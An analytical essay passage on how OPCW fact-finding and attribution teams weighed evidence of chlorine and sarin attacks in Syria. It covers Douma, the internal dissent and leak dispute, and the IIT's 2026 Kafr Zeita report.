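Early reports can also mislead governments that act on them. On 13 April the White House said it assessed "with confidence" that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons in Douma, and cited some information pointing to sarin as well as chlorine. American, British and French forces bombed Syrian government sites the next day. The FFM had not yet visited the town, and laboratories later found no trace of a nerve agent in its samples.

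The inspectors first reached a site on 21 April. Not all of the delay was obstruction. The UN's security department agreed with Syria and Russia that mines, explosives and sleeper cells made Douma dangerous. But the terms of access left the team dependent on one side of the war. Russian military police guarded it inside the town, Syrian officials accompanied it at the sites, and the security plan reduced the size of the team and the number of places it could visit on each trip. In the apartment block where most of the victims died, the Syrian officials would not open some locked flats that the inspectors wanted to see, saying they had no authority to force the doors.

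Both sides also had a chance to alter the evidence. Rebels still held Douma on the night of the attack, and the Russian police were there by the time the inspectors arrived. Witnesses said that nobody had secured the roof terrace where one of the gas cylinders lay and that many people could have reached it. Such tampering weakens a finding based on an object's exact position much more than one based on chemical traces inside a piece of wood.

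### What witnesses and bodies could show

The team interviewed 39 people: four doctors, seven other medical workers and 28 other witnesses. Eleven of them said that a chemical had affected them. Thirteen interviews took place in Damascus, and inspectors also interviewed witnesses in a neighbouring country, identified only as "Country X" in the OPCW's interim report (2018). The interviewers used a "free-recall" approach, in which witnesses first tell their story without prompting and then answer questions. This makes interviewers less likely to suggest answers to a witness.

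The witnesses disagreed. Some hospital staff described patients short of breath from dust and smoke after heavy shelling. One witness said that a stranger came into the emergency department shouting "Chemical! Chemical!", and that people then panicked and began washing and treating patients who didn't need it. Several medical workers thought the symptoms did not fit a chemical attack, though they said they had no experience treating the victims of one. Some witnesses remembered as many as 50 bodies on the hospital floor, while others said nobody had died there that day.

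People who had been sheltering in basements said they heard objects fall without a normal explosion and soon afterwards smelled something like cleaning products, but much stronger and more acidic. They coughed, vomited and struggled to breathe. Some saw a yellow or green cloud. By these accounts, most of those who went up to the roof or away to the west survived, and many who stayed inside died.

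The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW fact-finding mission*, a critical review of the FFM's methods, objects that the team merged all the testimony into a single account without analysing the gaps and discrepancies. This is partly fair. The FFM printed the contradictory statements, including those that hurt its conclusion, but its summary does not sort them by where each witness was interviewed. A reader therefore can't tell whether people interviewed in government-held Damascus gave one account and people interviewed abroad gave the other. This would matter a great deal because both groups may have had reasons to be careful about what they said. The *Briefing note* also criticises the FFM for holding new interviews in October 2018, six months after the first ones, without explaining why or how it had found the witnesses.

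The medical evidence was more limited than the testimony. The hospital had not registered its patients that day or run diagnostic tests on them, and residents had buried the dead before the inspectors arrived, so there were no autopsies. The OPCW considered exhuming bodies and raised the idea with Syria, which replied on 4 May with a list of conditions. The OPCW then dropped the idea because so much time had passed.

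Instead, the FFM gave toxicologists videos and photographs with metadata showing when they were recorded. Many of the victims had foam around the mouth and nose, none had visible injuries, and they seemed to have collapsed without trying to escape. The FFM concluded that the symptoms, their rapid onset and the number of people affected pointed to an inhaled toxic or irritating substance, but that it could not link them to a specific chemical.

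Symptoms alone can rarely establish that a weapon was used. In its report on an alleged attack in Aleppo, the OPCW (2020) described the patients' signs and symptoms as a general bodily response that many external factors could cause. To establish a medical cause, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission requires a biologically plausible link between exposure and outcome, the right order in time, and no likely alternative explanation. The last requirement is the hardest to meet in a town under bombardment, where people are also breathing smoke and dust.

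### Samples, custody and laboratories

Chlorine gas breaks down quickly, so nobody expected to find any after two weeks. The inspectors instead looked for stable compounds that chlorine can produce when it reacts with materials such as wood, and that those materials do not normally contain. They collected 129 samples and sent 44 for analysis in two rounds, starting with those most likely to be informative or to decay.

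The FFM found such compounds at both places where people had found cylinders. One compound in the wood could have come from chlorine gas, but also from an acid or certain other toxic gases. A second compound counted against those alternatives, which should not produce it, but household bleach could. The inspectors had seen no bleach stains or discolouration at either place, and in the bedroom where one cylinder lay, the lamps, pipes and drawer handles had all corroded. The FFM inferred that chlorine gas had probably been present. Each step of this argument is reasonable, but ruling out bleach relies on the absence of visible traces, and somebody who had cleaned up carefully might also have left none.

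A chain of custody records who has held a piece of evidence at every moment, so that nobody can swap or contaminate it without leaving a gap in the record. The inspectors themselves took the samples at the Douma sites while Syrian officials watched, and they sealed, photographed and filmed the samples. They unpacked them at the OPCW's laboratory in front of a Syrian representative and gave Syria a portion of each. A government that suspects a laboratory of inventing a result can then test its own portion.

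Samples that witnesses handed over are weaker evidence. Answering questions about the Douma report, the OPCW (2019) explained that the FFM had collected four of the eleven blood plasma samples itself, while witnesses had supplied the other seven. The custody record for those seven begins when the inspectors received them. Even a perfect record begins only when someone collects the sample. It can rule out contamination of a piece of wood between Douma and the laboratory, but not in the bedroom the week before.

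Designated laboratories, which are national laboratories that the OPCW has tested and approved, analyze the samples. The OPCW splits a sample between laboratories that work independently, so a contaminated instrument or a biased chemist in one country should produce a disagreement rather than a false finding. A finding would be in doubt if the laboratories disagreed or if only one had tested the crucial sample.

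The OPCW also sends laboratories control samples whose contents it already knows. In April 2018, after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia were poisoned in England, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read from a confidential laboratory report. He said the laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and suggested that it had poisoned the Skripals. According to Al-Bab, the OPCW replied that the BZ was in a control sample meant to check the laboratory's work. Lavrov had quoted a real result, but his listeners could not interpret it without knowing what the sample was for.

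### What the conclusion committed the team to

The FFM attached different degrees of confidence to different parts of its conclusion on Douma.

| Claim | How the FFM qualified it |
|---|---|
| Objects at both places had touched a substance containing reactive chlorine | No qualification |
| Someone used a toxic chemical as a weapon | "Reasonable grounds" |
| The chemical was chlorine gas | "Likely" |
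| The two cylinders were the source | "Possible" |
| One specific chemical caused the symptoms | The FFM could not say |

The FFM reported that witnesses had counted 43 dead, that something toxic had probably affected the victims, and that chlorine had probably been in the building. It did not conclude that chlorine had killed the 43 people. Newspapers naturally shortened these findings to a statement that the OPCW had confirmed a chlorine attack, and most readers inferred, perhaps rightly, that chlorine had caused the deaths.

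The finding in the second row of the table also required more than chemical evidence. Traces of chlorine in a bedroom do not show that a weapon was used, because the gas might have leaked from something stored there. The FFM therefore had to consider how the cylinders had arrived. One lay on a roof terrace with its nozzle over a hole in the concrete, and the other was on a bed beneath a hole in the roof. Independent experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy modelled the impacts for the FFM. They found that the damage at the terrace was consistent with the cylinder there having made the hole, and that the modelled hole above the bedroom matched the real one.

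The FFM stopped there and did not discuss what might have carried the cylinders or from what height they had fallen. But to show that someone had used a weapon, it had to publish evidence about how the weapon was delivered, and that evidence pointed to the side with aircraft.

### When the facts point to one side

An earlier example was the Ghouta attack of August 2013, when rockets carrying sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The UN inspectors, who could not assign blame either, established that someone had used sarin on a large scale. They also examined the rockets and their impact marks, and published the compass bearing of the rocket's path for two of the impact sites.

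Human Rights Watch and other analysts drew the two lines on a map and found that they crossed at a base of the Syrian Republican Guard. To many people, this seemed to show who was responsible, which the UN report had not done.

Richard Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, and Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then calculated how far the larger type of rocket could fly. They argued that its bulky warhead created so much drag that its range was far too short for a launch from the base. A bearing gives only a direction, so locating a launch site also requires either a distance or good reason to believe that both rockets came from the same place. Human Rights Watch had relied on the second.

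If Lloyd and Postol were right about the range, the point where the lines crossed did not establish where that rocket was launched. The bearing could still be correct, with the launch site much nearer along the same line. Nor does the objection show that rebels fired the rocket, since that would require knowing who held the ground within range that night. Nobody had asked the UN mission to find out, so outsiders argued about it with partial information. None of this affected the finding of sarin, which rested on samples and patients rather than on the angles the inspectors measured.

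The FFM investigated an attack on 4 February 2018 in Saraqib, a rebel-held town in Idlib province, where about eleven people needed treatment. It determined from the cylinders, witness testimony and environmental samples that the cylinders had released chlorine on impact. The FFM's report did not name the user, but witnesses gave a clue when they told the inspectors that a helicopter had dropped the munitions. TRT World pointed out that only the government's forces were known to have helicopters.

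The FFM could hardly have left out the helicopter, because it was also part of the evidence that an attack had occurred. Three years later, the IIT found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had carried out the attack, as Al-Monitor's *Probe finds Syrian air force likely used chlorine in 2018 attack* (2021) reported. By that standard, the obvious reading had been right. But the IIT had to investigate to reach that finding, while readers in 2018 were relying on statements that the FFM had collected for another purpose.

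Chemical analysis can also indicate a weapon's source. A chemical weapon usually contains impurities or additives, called markers, that reflect how it was made. Chemists can compare the markers in a sample from an attack with those in a known stock. This was possible for Syria because it had handed over its declared stockpile for destruction in 2014. Reuters reported in January 2018, in findings that TRT World later summarised, that laboratory tests had linked that stockpile to nerve agent attacks in Khan al-Assal and Ghouta in 2013 and Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

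A chemical match is stronger evidence than a bearing or a witness in one respect, because nobody at the scene can easily fake it. But it doesn't establish who released the chemical. That matters at Khan al-Assal, because the Syrian government blamed rebels for the attack and had itself asked the UN to investigate. A match with the government's stockpile makes that account less plausible but doesn't refute it, and three matches over four years make repeated theft by rebels less plausible still. Linking the chemical to the stockpile also depends on ruling out other producers, since a product made by the same method might carry the same markers.

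Markers help much less with chlorine, which is sold worldwide and was the weapon in most of the FFM's confirmed cases. Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a British chemical weapons expert, told TRT World that samples from Saraqib bore the "markers of the Syrian regime", by which he meant chemicals associated with sarin. In a chlorine attack, investigators would have to explain the presence of any other chemical before treating it as evidence of who was responsible.

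### The dispute inside the OPCW

The FFM published its final report on Douma on 1 March 2019. Russia rejected it and maintained that the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in rebel areas, had staged the attack (The National, *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma*, 2019). In May, a group of British academics who doubted the official account published a leaked document by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector.

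Henderson had studied the two cylinders and the damage around them. In a 15-page assessment, he found a "higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed" than that an aircraft had dropped them, according to the text in Al-Bab's *OPCW chief speaks about Douma leaked document* (2019). He judged only which explanation was likelier, but his assessment contradicted the experts on whom the FFM had relied, and the final report did not mention it.

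People still disagree about Henderson's standing. The journalist Aaron Maté, who supports the dissenters, describes him as a member of the Douma team. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), which is hostile to them, reports that he apparently carried out the study on his own initiative and without formal approval. The OPCW said it left the study out because it touched on who was responsible, which was outside the FFM's mandate. Officials told Henderson to give the study to the newly formed IIT.

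The other dissenter, Brendan Whelan, belonged to the FFM's team but stayed in Damascus during the site visits because he lacked the required field training. He was the main author of a first draft of more than 100 pages. The OPCW released a 34-page interim report from this draft in July 2018 while it carried out further analysis. Whelan's supporters accuse senior officials of trying, before that release, to replace his draft with a version that overstated the evidence. The OPCW responds that he and the other drafters agreed in writing to the text it eventually published.

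Whelan's most serious complaint concerned toxicology. In June 2018 he and colleagues went to Germany to consult military toxicologists. Drawing on leaked documents, Maté (2026) reports in *Highly Protected* that these experts thought the victims' rapid collapse and profuse foaming did not match chlorine, and that they raised the possibility that someone had staged the scene. The final report of March 2019 omits both the meeting and their opinion. When Whelan later challenged the OPCW in court, the organisation acknowledged that information from toxicology experts, which it had classified as "Highly Protected", did not appear in the published report.

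Admitting that the information was absent is not the same as admitting that it was correct or that someone left it out to mislead, so Maté is wrong to treat this as a confession that the OPCW buried the truth. It is still a bad omission. The FFM told readers that it had consulted toxicologists and that the chemical was likely to have been chlorine. If some of them had said that the deaths did not look like chlorine poisoning, readers needed to know that and why the team had decided otherwise. There might well be an answer, for instance that the videos showed bodies many hours after death, but the FFM did not give one.

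In October 2019 Whelan presented his case under a pseudonym to an invited panel in Brussels, and WikiLeaks published a series of internal documents over the following weeks. Some of the publicity exaggerated the documents' contents. According to Al-Bab, people reported that Whelan had claimed the first draft described Douma as "a non chemical-related event", but the draft had listed this as one possibility and had not ruled out a chemical attack.

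The OPCW opened an inquiry into the leaks and interviewed 29 people. Henderson declined to be interviewed, and Whelan replied with questions about procedure and scope. The investigators reported in February 2020 that both men had committed "deliberate and premeditated breaches of confidentiality", but found insufficient evidence that Whelan had leaked Henderson's assessment. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, told member states that the two were not whistleblowers but people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". He added that their information about the investigation was incomplete and their conclusions were wrong.

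The inquiry examined who had disclosed what. It did not compare Henderson's calculations with those of the FFM's experts or put the German toxicologists' opinion to other specialists, so Arias's verdict on the science rested on his authority, not on anything the inquiry had published. A tribunal of the International Labour Organisation, which hears employment disputes at international bodies, later found that the OPCW had not followed due process in censuring Whelan, one of the dissenters, and awarded him 20,000 of the 350,000 euros he had sought. The judges likewise ruled on disciplinary procedure, not on what happened in Douma, though Whelan's supporters called the decision a vindication.

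### What the second investigation added

The IIT investigated the Douma attack from January 2021 to December 2022. In its third report (OPCW, 2023), the team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian Arab Air Force helicopter, operating under the control of an elite military unit called the Tiger Forces, had flown from Dumayr airbase that evening and dropped both cylinders. The IIT also identified four alleged perpetrators but did not publish their names, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

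To reach its conclusion, the IIT had to reconsider whether a chemical attack had occurred, a question the FFM had already answered. One of its four scenarios was that no chemical attack had occurred and someone had used chemicals afterwards to stage one. It considered whether rebels might have placed cylinders beside holes left by earlier shelling, brought in the bodies of people who had died elsewhere, poured bleach around the rooms, or dropped the cylinders from neighbouring buildings. It consulted a third designated laboratory in addition to the FFM's two, commissioned drop tests from two outside institutions, and had experts simulate almost 80,000 trajectories. It found no concrete information to support the staging theories, and Syria and Russia supplied none when asked.

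The IIT strengthened the finding of use and named the user. The FFM had called it "possible" that the cylinders were the source of the chlorine and had not said what killed the victims. The IIT concluded that the cylinder on the terrace had ruptured and rapidly released very concentrated chlorine, killing 43 people whom the IIT could name. The cylinder in the bedroom had ruptured only partially and leaked slowly, which explains why it only mildly affected the people who came to look at it.

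Arias also explained to the UN Security Council why people died both in the basement and on the upper floors. Chlorine is heavier than air, so it spread into the basement. Some residents knew this and moved upstairs, but the cylinder was releasing gas on the roof. He called both areas "lethal places to stay", according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

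The IIT had some of the same handicaps as the FFM and some new ones. Syria refused it access to the sites, and in July 2021 told the OPCW that an Israeli air raid had destroyed the cylinders at a military facility the month before. Syriac Press' *OPCW* (2021) adds that in November 2020 they had been at another declared location, 60 kilometres away. The IIT could still use the FFM's samples, but no independent engineer can now examine the cylinders to settle the argument with Henderson.

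Maté's remaining objection is about the foam. The IIT consulted a toxicologist new to the case, who found the symptoms consistent overall with very concentrated chlorine. Maté argues that this expert assessed only witnesses' accounts and did not address the foam in the videos or the German opinion. If that is right, the OPCW has still not answered its first set of experts directly. Even so, the rest of the evidence makes a helicopter attack much more likely than a staged one. To stage it, people would have had to plant two cylinders under bombardment, leave convincing chemical traces in two buildings and account for 43 named residents who were dead, and the actual cause of those deaths would still need explaining.

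### Whether the argument was about use or about the user

If Henderson was right that somebody placed the cylinders by hand, that person might still have opened them and gassed the people in the building, which would count as use. Or the scene might have been faked, with no attack at all. Henderson's assessment was evidence against the Syrian air force being the user, but it could not show which of these happened, so the FFM's finding of use could still have been correct.

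The German toxicologists' opinion was a greater threat to the finding that a chemical weapon was used. If chlorine did not kill the victims and the laboratories found no nerve agent, no known chemical weapon explained the deaths. Even so, the opinion would not have removed the evidence of the chlorine traces or of the survivors who smelled gas in the basements. The dispute was therefore about both whether a weapon was used and who used it, but the two dissenters made different cases, which their supporters usually presented as one.

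The FFM published an engineering analysis of how the cylinders arrived because it needed one to show that someone had used them as weapons. Henderson's rival analysis of the same holes in the concrete was therefore relevant to use as well. The OPCW could fairly say that how a cylinder arrived also bears on who sent it, but the mandate was still a poor reason for leaving his analysis out. If Henderson's work was unauthorised or technically weak, the FFM could have said so and shown where it went wrong. By treating the question as outside the mandate, the OPCW made an ordinary disagreement between engineers look like something it was hiding.

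The narrow mandate did little to protect the finding. Almost four years passed before another team could say publicly why a helicopter, rather than staging, was the best explanation.

The mandate of the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM), which barred it from naming anybody, may have helped it gather evidence. Syria invited the FFM in April 2018 and let its inspectors take samples from the rooms in Douma, although they got in late and found some doors locked. Syria never admitted the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which later named the Syrian air force. The IIT would have had far less evidence for that finding without the wood, metal and concrete samples the FFM had collected.

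## Naming the perpetrator through an international body

On the evening of 1 October 2016, people in the Wadi al-Aanz valley, near the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita, heard a helicopter and then an impact, but not the loud explosion of an ordinary barrel bomb. Some soon noticed a smell like chlorine cleaning products and began to cough and struggle for breath. The next morning, first responders photographed a yellow gas cylinder at the foot of a slope. The FFM received the cylinder in April 2017, and the OPCW has kept it since.

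In January 2022 the FFM concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used this chlorine cylinder as a weapon and that it had released a toxic irritant. In March 2024 the IIT took up the question of who was responsible.

The OPCW published the result in January 2026 as the IIT's fifth report. The team identified the irritant as chlorine gas and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian Arab Air Force Mi-8/17 helicopter had dropped the cylinder. The helicopter had flown from Hama airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, the same elite unit as at Douma. The IIT also described how the armed forces' General Command had delegated the authority to use chlorine. The gas injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more, but nobody died.

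The IIT's evidence is strongest for the helicopter, weaker for the airbase, weaker still for the unit, and weakest for the people who gave the orders.

### Four explanations for one cylinder

The IIT began with four explanations of what might have happened:

- Someone released a chemical in the valley and left a cylinder from an earlier attack there to incriminate the government. The victims' symptoms would have been real.
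- Nobody used a chemical weapon. Someone planted an empty commercial cylinder, and people acted out symptoms for the camera.
- An aircraft delivered the chemical.
- Someone launched or released it in another way, for example from a weapon on the ground.

For each explanation, the IIT also asked whether the people involved had acted under orders or on their own initiative. The first two explanations both involve staging, but only the second would overturn the FFM's finding that an attack took place. The IIT therefore had to test that finding again to identify who was responsible.

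The circumstances suggest that a chemical attack on the open valley would have had military value, though Syria's former government had argued that it would have been futile. Opposition groups had launched an offensive towards the city of Hama at the end of August, partly to relieve their besieged allies in Aleppo, and by the end of October they had hit Hama airbase and a nearby command centre 35 times. They used caves in the valley as command positions. The cylinder landed beside two ventilation openings on top of one cave system. Chlorine is heavier than air, so it could sink into the caves and force fighters out, which gave a commander a fairly obvious reason to use it.

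Over 21 months the IIT reviewed more than 15,600 files (about 980 gigabytes). It assessed 53 witness statements, more than half of which the FFM had taken earlier, and data from 13 samples, including 12 new ones that the IIT took from the cylinder in October 2024. It also hired nine outside experts, none of whom had worked on the case before.

### What the cylinder could show

If chlorine had escaped through the broken top of the cylinder, it should have left more traces there than further down. Two laboratories found about seven times as much chloride in the rust on the neck as in the rust on the body. Reactive chlorine also attacks the fatty acids in the cylinder's paint and leaves a distinctive compound, and one laboratory measured 21 times as much of this compound at the neck as on the body.

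Bleach can produce the same compound, so the paint alone could not rule out that someone had used bleach, but the brass valve could. Its top had sheared off, and photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show that the broken surface had turned red-brown. Chlorine gas does this by stripping zinc out of the brass and leaving copper behind. When a forensic laboratory exposed fresh brass to several chemicals, chlorine gas reproduced the colour within 30 minutes, bleach turned the metal black-green, and hydrochloric acid caused only slight brown discolouration after a day.

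The colour also gave a rough date. The IIT had photographs of a similar valve from the 2018 attack on Saraqib, where a layer of corrosion had covered the red-brown metal within two weeks. The Kafr Zeita cylinder must therefore have been exposed to chlorine gas shortly before someone photographed it. Since the IIT knew of no other reported attack with a gas cylinder nearby at the right time, it ruled out a cylinder left over from an earlier strike. This assumes people would have reported such an attack, which is reasonable in an area with many medical workers and aircraft spotters. But the corrosion evidence does not rule out someone carrying a full cylinder up the hill that evening and opening it.

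The damage to the metal is evidence against that possibility. The nose of the cylinder had bulged, which happens when the liquid inside slams forward on impact. A ballistics expert simulated collisions with rocky ground and matched the damage to an impact at about 120 metres a second, within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the slope. There were no tall buildings nearby, and the ridge stood only 20 to 30 metres above the valley floor. An object dropped from 30 metres reaches about 24 metres a second. To reach 120 metres a second, it would have to fall more than 700 metres, even without air resistance, unless it was already moving fast when released.

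The IIT also considered whether the cylinder had been launched from the ground. The cylinder showed no sign of a rocket motor, and a gun would have needed a barrel five to ten times the calibre of modern field artillery to fire it. The FFM had found no traces of explosives, so it seems that nobody used them to deform the cylinder.

A second expert then calculated more than 40,000 trajectories, from heights between 100 and 2,200 metres and at speeds between 10 and 300 metres a second. Three kinds of flight matched the damage: a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast helicopter above 550 metres, or an aeroplane flying unusually slowly below 150 metres. The second expert was looking for flights that would end in an impact at 120 metres a second, a figure that came from the first expert. If that figure was badly wrong, the large number of simulations would not correct the error.

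The aeroplane was the least likely of the three. It would have had to fly from north-west to south-east, a path that no witness described, and 20 people said they had seen or heard a helicopter. The IIT thought the steel-strap frame that had held the cylinder was too weak to hang reliably under an aircraft, so the crew had probably pushed the cylinder out of a cargo bay. According to its markings, the cylinder weighed 90 kilograms empty and could hold 160 kilograms of chlorine. At that weight, the Mi-8/17 was one of the few helicopters in Syria that could have carried it and let a crew manoeuvre it out by hand.

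### From a helicopter to an airbase

The IIT then looked for the place the helicopter had come from, again by elimination.

| Airfields left | How the IIT got there |
|---|---|
| 13 | An Mi-8/17 could have reached Kafr Zeita from these |
| 7 | Opposition forces held the other six and are not known to have flown crewed aircraft |
| 6 | Aleppo's airport was too close to the front line and more than 100 kilometres from the target |
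| 4 | Satellite images from August to October 2016 showed no Mi-8/17 at two of them |
| 1 | Witness statements and advice from former pilots and military experts pointed to Hama |

The last step depends on a different kind of evidence from the others. Satellite images could not distinguish Hama from the other three bases with suitable helicopters: Khmeimim, Al-Shayrat and T4. They showed four Mi-8/17s at Hama on 13 September and five on 5 October. An image from the day after the attack also showed two helicopters, but not clearly enough to identify the type. The images prove that Hama had the right aircraft, but not that one took off that evening.

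For that, the IIT relied on people, including at least five spotters on duty around Hama, who watched for aircraft and listened to pilots' radio traffic to warn people below. The distances also suggest Hama, which is 34 kilometres from Kafr Zeita, while the nearest of the other three bases is 75 kilometres away.

One piece of evidence counts against the finding. In September 2025 Syria's new government gave the IIT flight records for Hama on the day of the attack, and they list no Mi-8/17 taking off at a suitable time. The IIT treats the missing entry as neutral. Experts told it that leaving a chemical mission out of the official records would fit the secrecy of such flights. That is plausible, but if an entry would have counted as proof, its absence should count at least slightly against the finding.

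Russia is harder to rule out. Only the Russian and Syrian air forces controlled the skies over Kafr Zeita, both flew Mi-8/17s in Syria, and Russian forces worked closely with the Tiger Forces. The IIT says it obtained no information that anyone except the Syrian air force had operated this helicopter. But it could not make Russia hand over flight records, so it might not have obtained such information even if it existed. The case for Syria therefore depends on the link to Hama, where a Syrian squadron flew these helicopters, and on similar attacks that the IIT had already attributed to the Syrian air force. This evidence makes Syria much more likely than Russia to have operated the helicopter, but it is less direct than the evidence that there was a helicopter.

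### From the airbase to the people in command

The helicopters at Hama formally belonged to the air force's 255th Squadron, but the IIT concluded that the air force had assigned several of them to the Tiger Forces, who were fighting to stop the opposition's advance on the city. The IIT cited documents and at least one witness, and it had found the same arrangement in earlier cases.

The IIT then described how chlorine attacks were organised at that stage of the war. The General Command, under the authority of the president, had delegated the decision to use chlorine to operational commanders. The head of air force intelligence passed requests for chemical weapons to the units that arranged their delivery and loading, and the commander of Hama airbase kept the helicopters fuelled and airworthy. For the delegation, the published text cites only "information obtained by the IIT", so readers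 cannot check this claim as they can the argument about the brass valve.

Knowing how commanders normally got permission also does not show who gave the order on 1 October. The IIT could not establish the chain of command for this attack with the certainty it required. It found no sign that a rogue unit was responsible, and it noted that the chief of staff had visited a command post 28 kilometres from Kafr Zeita that day. Syria's state news agency had also reported a meeting of senior officers on the same mountain as that post on the day of the Ltamenah hospital attack in 2017. These coincidences are suggestive, but generals tend to visit a front when the fighting is fierce, which is also when a commander might use chlorine.

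The team added that even if authority had been delegated, responsibility "always also rests with the higher authority". Many lawyers would agree, but this is a judgement about who should answer for an act, which the IIT is supposed to leave to others.

### Whether a new design rules out staging

Kafr Zeita was the first documented attack in which a chlorine cylinder had a metal frame with three stabilising fins. The fins and a steel cap on the nose made the cylinder more likely to land head first and burst. The same design was found later at Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma, and the IIT calls it the de facto standard for the Syrian armed forces' chlorine munitions. The IIT argues that anyone staging an attack to blame the government would have copied a weapon the government was already known to use, and would have needed "clairvoyance" to invent the design it was about to adopt.

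This argument has some force, but it does not exclude staging. The design was also new for the air force, so it was somewhat surprising whoever made it, and someone staging an attack could have thought of putting fins on a falling object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 20% chance that the air force would have used this design by then and a 2% chance that someone staging an attack would have come up with it. The design would then reduce the odds of staging, relative to a real air attack, by a factor of ten. If the two had seemed equally likely before, the chance of staging would fall from 50% to about 9%. That is a useful reduction, but it depends on two probabilities that nobody knows.

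A more serious problem is that the argument relies on the IIT's other conclusions. The design counts as the government's because the IIT had attributed the later attacks to the government. A sceptic who thinks rebels staged those attacks too could say that a single rebel workshop made all the cylinders, so nobody had to predict the later design. The argument therefore counts only against the claim that someone imitated a government design.

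The impact damage is better evidence because it counts against both. A workshop can weld fins onto a cylinder, but dropping one from several hundred metres requires an aircraft. The ballistics expert thought that reproducing the bulge artificially would have been exceedingly complex. Reproducing the chemical traces would also have required a skilled team with several chemicals, and the IIT found no sign of such a team. The design could not have been sufficient evidence on its own, but alongside these findings it makes an already unlikely explanation a little less likely.

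### What the investigators could not get

The IIT cannot compel anyone to give evidence. Syria's former government refused to let it into the country and never answered its June 2024 request for information. The team asked other states for help, but they could choose what to share. The team also decided not to approach some potential witnesses because contact might have put them in danger.

The IIT received audio recordings said to be of the helicopter pilot talking to flight control at Hama. If genuine, they would have supplied the evidence missing from the satellite images and flight records. But the team could not authenticate them, and its factual findings do not mention them.

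The IIT did not visit the valley either. By the time it was allowed into Syria, security and logistical problems kept it away from Kafr Zeita, and its experts expected to find little at a site that had suffered years of further damage. The cave hospital 300 metres from the point of impact was completely destroyed in 2021. The lack of a visit mattered less because the most important object, the cylinder, was already in OPCW storage. The FFM had received it six months after the attack, so someone could have tampered with it, but the photographs from the first morning already show the dented nose and the red-brown valve.

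The IIT's report came more than nine years after the attack. The FFM took over five years to publish its finding, the IIT began its investigation another two years later, and that investigation took nearly two more. Part of this delay resulted from the IIT's mandate, which requires it to wait for the FFM's finding.

Witnesses had trouble recalling details after so long, and at least one detail in their accounts conflicts with the IIT's timeline. At least 14 of them described a dark yellow cloud lit by the setting sun, but the IIT puts sunset at 18:16 and the attack between 19:00 and 19:40, with the first alert on social media at 19:17. The witnesses may have meant the last light of dusk, though there can't have been much of it. The IIT does not discuss the discrepancy. The case against the air force is hardly affected, since it doesn't depend on the cloud's colour, but the discrepancy is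 a reason to be careful with the parts of the case that depend mainly on memory.

The public version also hides the officers' names, so the public can learn which unit the IIT holds responsible but not which people. Every OPCW member state can read the names in a classified annex. A likely reason for withholding them from the public is that the IIT does not decide criminal guilt and the people it identifies have not had a chance to defend themselves in court. Secrecy can't be the only purpose, since the OPCW has also blacked out the name of the president who fled Syria in December 2024.

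### When Syria began to cooperate

The government fell on 8 December 2024, nine months into the Kafr Zeita investigation. The following February the OPCW's Director-General went to Damascus with a delegation that included a member of the IIT, the first to enter Syria. The new president promised full access. IIT investigators returned in June and September 2025, and on the second visit officials gave them documents about the attack. No Syrian government had cooperated with an IIT investigation before.

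The cooperation changed the finding less than one might expect, because it came late, the flight records did not show the flight, and the order for the attack remained untraced. The new authorities also had a motive to pin crimes on the government they had overthrown, so investigators have to authenticate their documents as carefully as anybody else's. The flight's absence from the records is mildly reassuring, because someone forging evidence against the old government would presumably have included it.

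The longer-term benefits may be greater. In its first report, the IIT concluded, without access to Syria, that Su-22 aeroplanes from Shayrat airbase dropped sarin bombs on Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017. In May 2026 Syria's mission to the OPCW announced that search teams had found 54 aerial bombs similar to those used at Ltamenah, according to SANA's *بعثة سوريا لدى منظمة الحظر*. Syria made the comparison itself, but Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* notes that OPCW experts independently confirmed the discovery of dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Although the find does not show who dropped bombs in 2017, it makes it harder to argue that the former government had no such weapons left after it handed over its declared stockpile.

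Documents could eventually fill the gaps in the chain of command. Jeles (2026), in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*, reports that Syria gave the OPCW around 100,000 documents. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026), a Syrian minister told the OPCW's members in November that it was more than 100,000 pages, which may mean far fewer documents. He added that Syria had arranged interviews with witnesses and opened sites that inspectors had never been able to enter. If the old government wrote down its orders and requests for munitions, and nobody destroyed them, those records would be more useful to the IIT than another satellite image.

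### Five reports on seven attacks

The IIT has reached a finding in every case on which it has published a report.

| Report | Attack | Agent | Actor named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force, 50th Brigade |
| | Ltamenah hospital, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Second, April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force helicopter under the Tiger Forces |
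| Third, January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force helicopter under the Tiger Forces |
| Fourth, February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Units of ISIL |
| Fifth, January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force helicopter under the Tiger Forces |

The two sarin attacks on Ltamenah affected at least 16 people in one case and at least 60 in the other. The OPCW could name the type of aeroplane, the brigade, the airbase and the model of bomb, but it could not trace the orders. Its Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) has been more precise about equipment and units than about the people who made the decisions in all of its cases against the air force.

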